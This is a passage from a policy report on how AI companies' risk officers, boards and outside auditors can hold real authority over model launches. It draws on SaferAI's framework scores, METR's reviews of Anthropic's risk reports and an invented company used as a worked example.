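The officer also has to weigh the financial cost of objecting. Suppose the officer has $5 million in shares and a 30% chance of losing them after objecting. The expected cost is then $1.5 million, and if management is going to launch anyway, the only result is a written record of the objection. If the board controls the shares and the chance of losing them falls to 5%, the expected cost falls to $250,000.

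A fine for keeping quiet would have to be large to outweigh the $1.5 million at stake. Abarca paid the equivalent of about $100,000, which is less than a tenth of that amount, even if an officer were certain to be fined. At AI companies' levels of pay, protecting the officer's shares would probably do more than a fine of the size Britain imposed on Abarca.

When exposure is likely, management will probably give way, so the officer has more to gain by objecting. But management also has more reason to prevent the objection, by choosing a mild officer or wearing down a firm one before anything is in writing.

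The model leaves out that possibility and much else. Nobody knows the real chances, and a chief executive who thinks an AI model is safe will put the expected harm near zero. The model also does not account for whether the officer is right, so a 90% chance of exposure would stop a harmless launch as easily as a dangerous one. It treats each launch as a single event, though an officer who objects to everything loses influence over time. It also assumes everyone acts for money, but Daniel Kokotajlo did not when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

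### The case against a strong officer

An officer may misread a test, dislike a colleague or say no because it feels safer. These risks are a good argument against giving an officer the last word, but a weaker one against a veto that the board can lift. The board could also ask an outside specialist for a second opinion within a few days.

An officer who has worked with the same executives for years may come to share their view of what matters and approve whatever they send, which is hard for others to notice. If that officer has an impressive title and strong legal protection, they could make everyone else less careful, as some banks' risk officers may have done. Fixed terms help, as does leaving some power with other people, such as researchers who can stop a test and auditors who report directly to the board.

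Delaying a release can also do harm. A model that finds software flaws could help hospitals repair their systems, and every week without it leaves the flaws open to attackers. An officer who blocks a release should therefore have to explain what evidence would change their mind and how soon the company could get it. Often the company can release a model to some users while testing continues, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

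The hardest objection to answer is that a rival may launch anyway. A company that waits could lose customers, and the public could face the same danger from a less careful developer. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a single government project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying about competing companies, though it would still have foreign rivals. Separate companies can't escape the problem alone, but Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall everywhere if each company judges its risks against what the others are doing.

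A law that gave every developer's risk officer the same powers would reduce the disadvantage to any one company, but it would not bind developers in countries without such a law. Until such a law exists, a board can decide that a rival's launch justifies lifting a veto, as long as the directors put that reason in writing. In doing so, they may find that the rival's model is less similar to their own than the sales department believed.

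### Which mechanisms to adopt first

The mechanisms below are ranked by how much each would probably add, starting with the most. The ranking is a judgement, because nobody has compared these mechanisms at AI companies.

| Mechanism | What it adds | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto that only the board can lift | Stops the launch and brings the dispute to directors | High: the chief executive gives up power, though no new law is needed |
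| Every override goes to the board and a regulator | Makes a hidden override much less likely | Low for the board; medium for the regulator, which needs a law or an agreement |
| Board controls appointment, pay and removal | Makes objecting much less costly for the officer | Low: the board can adopt it by itself |
| Certificate for each version of a model | Prevents skipped tests and untested changes | Medium: the company needs a precise list of tests and a technical block |
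| Right to stop training or tests | Catches dangers that arise before a launch | Medium: needs time limits and protection against misuse |
| Two signatures without a rule for deadlock | Makes the officer's consent visible | Low, but the officer's power remains unclear |
| Pay not tied to launches | Removes one reason to stay quiet | Low for bonuses; high for shares |
| Personal liability | Discourages careless approval; may encourage defensiveness | High: needs a law and a regulator willing to enforce it |
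| Notice when the officer leaves | Alerts a regulator to a vacancy or a dispute | Low |

A company that wants the most protection for the least trouble should start by giving the board control of the officer's job and requiring that every override go to the directors. It could adopt both rules at one board meeting. It should add the veto soon afterwards, because an officer whose job is well protected may still be unable to stop a launch. Legislators should begin by requiring reports to a regulator, which would work under almost any company structure. Personal liability can wait until the officer has enough power to be fairly held responsible.

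## How an outsider can judge whether the officer has real authority

Outsiders can read a published rule that gives a company's risk officer a veto, but learning whether the officer would dare to use it is much harder. Researchers have scored the published rules, and a few outside reviewers have seen some of the unpublished information behind them.

### Scores for published frameworks

The most detailed scores for safety frameworks come from Stelling and colleagues, who assessed 12 developers for the nonprofit SaferAI in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. They published all 780 scores, each with the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the evidence for any score.

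Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The study also includes a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the 12 on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Peer ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
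| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, which includes the risk officer's role. A company could therefore improve a lot by copying its rivals' rules, without waiting for better science.

Anthropic scored 75% on the criterion for an executive risk officer because it described a similar post in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it fully. Microsoft's framework, for instance, refers to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme but does not name them, which is presumably the kind of mention that earned 25%. The other eight companies apparently scored nothing.

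These scores measure what a company has written down. A developer could score 75% by describing the post at length, even if it ignored the person who held it, and one with a powerful risk officer but a short framework would score zero. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice, that they checked whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic and OpenAI have published new frameworks since the study.

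An outsider can learn more from these documents by comparing successive versions. The study found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and companies do not always publish a list of changes. If last year's framework required the officer's approval and this year's requires only consultation, the officer has lost a power, even if the company describes the new framework as stronger governance.

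The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, covers more than frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains. In 2025 no company earned an overall grade above C+. The institute credited OpenAI that year for publishing its full whistleblowing policy, but it had no way to grade how OpenAI would treat the next people who raised a concern.

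### What auditors can ask to see

An auditor can ask for material the company did not publish, such as minutes, early drafts and rejected recommendations. Suppose the risk officer's first draft advised waiting three weeks, the final version approved the launch, and nobody ran a new test in between. Someone who read only the published report would see that the officer approved the launch, but an auditor who had seen the first draft could interview the officer and the testers separately and ask who changed the advice.

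*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that internal auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. Research on other industries links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Few AI companies have publicly adopted the idea, and seven of the 12 frameworks in the SaferAI study scored zero on involving internal audit.

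*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes audits of the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. A model audit gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it is expensive, can delay a launch and goes out of date quickly. A governance audit covers release decisions, how staff raise concerns, and the controls on overrides. It costs less, causes less delay and stays useful for longer, because decision-making rules change more slowly than models.

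Developers have mostly commissioned expensive expert assessments of what their models can do. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. A report on whether a model can hack a bank may be excellent, but outsiders can't tell from it whether the chief executive read it.

Companies have a legitimate reason to restrict what auditors see, since code and test results could help a rival or a criminal. But an auditor judging a risk officer's authority mostly needs internal reports and interviews. The auditor doesn't need to see the questions in a pathogen test to establish that an executive dismissed a warning about the test. For more sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues suggest tiers of access and secure rooms.

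Audit frequency is a bigger practical problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a developer audited annually could launch three between audits. They also consider quarterly audits, quick reviews of a single event and continuous checks. A quick review would suit an override, because the people involved would still remember what happened and probably still work at the company.

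### How management can capture the auditors

Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal auditors, even though they formally report to the board. This can happen without bribes or threats, because the auditors work in the same building as managers, depend on them for documents and may one day want a job in another department. If they learn that questions about launches cause trouble, they may instead write accurate reports on less contentious subjects, such as passwords.

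Directors can check whether the audit plan, which the head of internal audit proposes and the board approves, covers release decisions. It is a bad sign if the plan hasn't covered one in two years, or if the head of audit came from the product team and expects to return there.

A company can also hire outsiders to do the work, or have its own head of audit lead a team of outside specialists. Outsiders' careers depend less on the company's goodwill, but sharing secrets with them increases the security risk. They still depend on the company for access and usually for a fee. So will the auditors whom the Accord's signatories must hire by December 31, which makes an auditor's contract as important as its reputation.

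METR, the research group that evaluates AI models, has worked for Anthropic on varying terms:

- For a September 2026 summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked unpaid. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.
- For an October review of how Anthropic assessed the risk of misaligned models, the company could veto publication or remove any passage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that it removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.
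- For two November publications, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the missing material was important to a finding.

The November terms are the most useful to an outsider, because readers at least know where the gaps are. Under a veto, an unfavourable review might never appear, and nobody outside would know it existed. Anthropic apparently didn't use its veto in October, but a reviewer who knows the company has one may write more gently. Working unpaid removes one source of pressure, though an evaluator still has to worry about being invited back.

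### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In an earlier review, from May 2026, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged the report's evidence inadequate. A staff survey was too small and too crude, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but later evidence about the model supported it.

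Anthropic published its next report, which covered the period to July 15, on August 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, but by less than a factor of two.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that the company reaches if it finds or expects that its models improve as much in one year as they would in two without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speedup. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

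METR read a private version of the August report that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. "Less than two" was accurate, but it would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.2.

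In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR was criticising how Anthropic had presented a close call. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

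METR also published a broader assessment, based on 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. Most of its team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimated speedup is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

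Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but a company with something to hide would give the same reason. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress should demand the full version.

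### The threshold announcement

Anthropic announced on November 10, five days after METR's publications, that it had met the threshold. The order of events makes it tempting to conclude that METR forced the admission, but the company's own filings for its stock-market listing complicate this:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic or METR published |
| --- | --- |
| August 14 | Anthropic's risk report puts the acceleration below a factor of two |
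| October 26 | Anthropic warns investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review and its broader assessment |
| November 9 | Anthropic says it does not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it is uncertain |
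| November 10 | Anthropic says the company has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Anthropic was therefore preparing investors for the announcement before METR published anything. It also based its decision on what it expected from future models, while METR's review had disputed a statement about the past. But METR's researchers had been questioning Anthropic's staff since August and could have influenced them long before November. New data or cautious lawyers could also explain the timing.

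Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk report is adequate, so both presumably accepted the wording in August. The public does not know whether the officer had wanted "roughly two", but an auditor with access to the drafts and staff comments could quickly find out.

It isn't clear who Anthropic's officer was in November 2026. The company gave the post to Jared Kaplan in 2024, but Brinsa identifies his predecessor, Sam McCandlish, as the officer. Brinsa may have used an old title, or McCandlish may have returned to the job. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and defended the redactions as commercially necessary, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check.

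Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders should therefore read a company's securities filings as well as its safety pages. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so the company has a strong reason to write it carefully.

Filings are also good evidence of who controls the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the board, and that her brother Dario, the chief executive, also sits on it. An officer who wanted to appeal against the chief executive would therefore need the support of the directors the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose.

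### Ten questions to ask

An outsider can answer some of the questions below from public documents. An investor, a large customer or a candidate for the risk officer's job can ask the company the rest, and a regulator may be able to demand the evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of a paper appointment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who holds the post, and how long has it stood empty in the past two years? | Dated announcements of each appointment and departure | No name, a series of interim holders, or launches during a vacancy |
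| What else does the officer run? | A job description and an organisation chart | The officer also leads research or sales |
| Who can dismiss the officer or cut the officer's pay? | The board committee's written rules, or the officer's contract | The chief executive can do it alone |
| What happens to a launch if the officer refuses to approve it? | The exact wording of the safety framework | The company only has to "consult" the officer |
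| When did an objection last change a launch that management wanted? | The date, what changed and what the delay cost | The only examples are launches that management was glad to drop |
| When did management last overrule the officer, and who was told? | A record of the override, with the date directors received it | The company has no records, or says nobody has ever disagreed |
| Who controls the officer's staff and computing power? | A budget that the board approved | The officer has to ask the head of research for time on the chips |
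| Does the officer meet directors without the chief executive? | Minutes, or a rule that requires such meetings | Directors hear the officer's views only through management |
| Who has checked these answers, and what could they publish? | The auditor's contract and list of evidence | The auditor tested only the models, or the company could edit the findings |
| What happened to the last officer, and to staff who objected? | Their own accounts and their later careers | They left soon after an objection and cannot discuss it |

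An outsider should not add the answers up to a score, because a good answer to one question can't always make up for a bad answer to another. An officer with a hundred staff but no way to stop a launch can only advise. The answer about the last objection that changed a launch is usually the most informative, since it concerns something that happened. This example is more convincing if the delay made the company lose a customer or miss an important date, because a company could easily arrange a harmless two-day delay every year to have an example ready.

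A company may have good security reasons for refusing to describe a disputed test, but it has little reason to conceal who holds the post or who can dismiss them. A new officer may have no disagreements to report yet. If there are still none after several years and a dozen launches, that suggests the officer isn't looking very hard or nobody is writing the disagreements down.

### The test applied to an invented company

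Larkfield AI is an invented developer with 900 employees. Its framework states that no model may be launched without the written approval of its chief risk officer, Marta Solheim. She has no research or product duties, and Larkfield describes her post over two pages, so it would probably do well in a study that scored documents. An investor asks the ten questions and gets these answers:

| Subject | What the investor learns | Judgement |
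| --- | --- | --- |
| Holder and vacancies | Solheim started in February. The post had been empty for five months, and Larkfield launched two models in that time | Weak |
| Other duties | None | Strong |
| Dismissal and pay | The chief executive decides both and then informs the board | Weak |
| Refusal to approve | The launch stops. If the post is empty, the chief executive may sign as acting risk officer | Strong while she holds the post |
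| Last objection that changed a launch | In June she held back a coding agent for nine days, and Larkfield missed a trade conference | Strong |
| Last override | Larkfield says there has never been one and keeps no record | Unknown |
| Staff and computing power | She has 14 staff, but the head of research allocates the chips | Weak |
| Access to directors | She meets the board's safety committee alone every quarter | Strong |
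| Outside checks | An auditor confirmed that every launch had a signed approval, but interviewed nobody and saw no drafts | Weak |
| Previous officer | He left for "personal reasons" and declines to comment | Unknown |

Solheim's veto lasts only as long as the chief executive is willing to keep her. The chief executive can dismiss her on Monday, sign the approval as acting risk officer on Tuesday and launch the model on Wednesday without breaking Larkfield's framework. The two answers that allow this are much worse together than separately, so Larkfield is weaker than its average-looking count of four strong answers, four weak ones and two unknowns suggests.

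The auditor's report is correct that every launch had a signature, but it misses that the chief executive signed for the two launches during the vacancy.

The delay in June is still evidence that Solheim has real authority. Larkfield wanted to show the coding agent at the conference but didn't, because she refused. She can probably stop a launch when that means missing a conference. Nobody knows whether she could stop one if the delay would cost a year's revenue, and her contract suggests that she couldn't.

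The investor could ask Larkfield to require the board's consent before anyone dismisses the risk officer, and to bar management from signing in the officer's place while the post is empty. These changes would fit on half a page and do more for Solheim's authority than another ten staff. If the chief executive objects, the investor will have learned something that the framework did not reveal.
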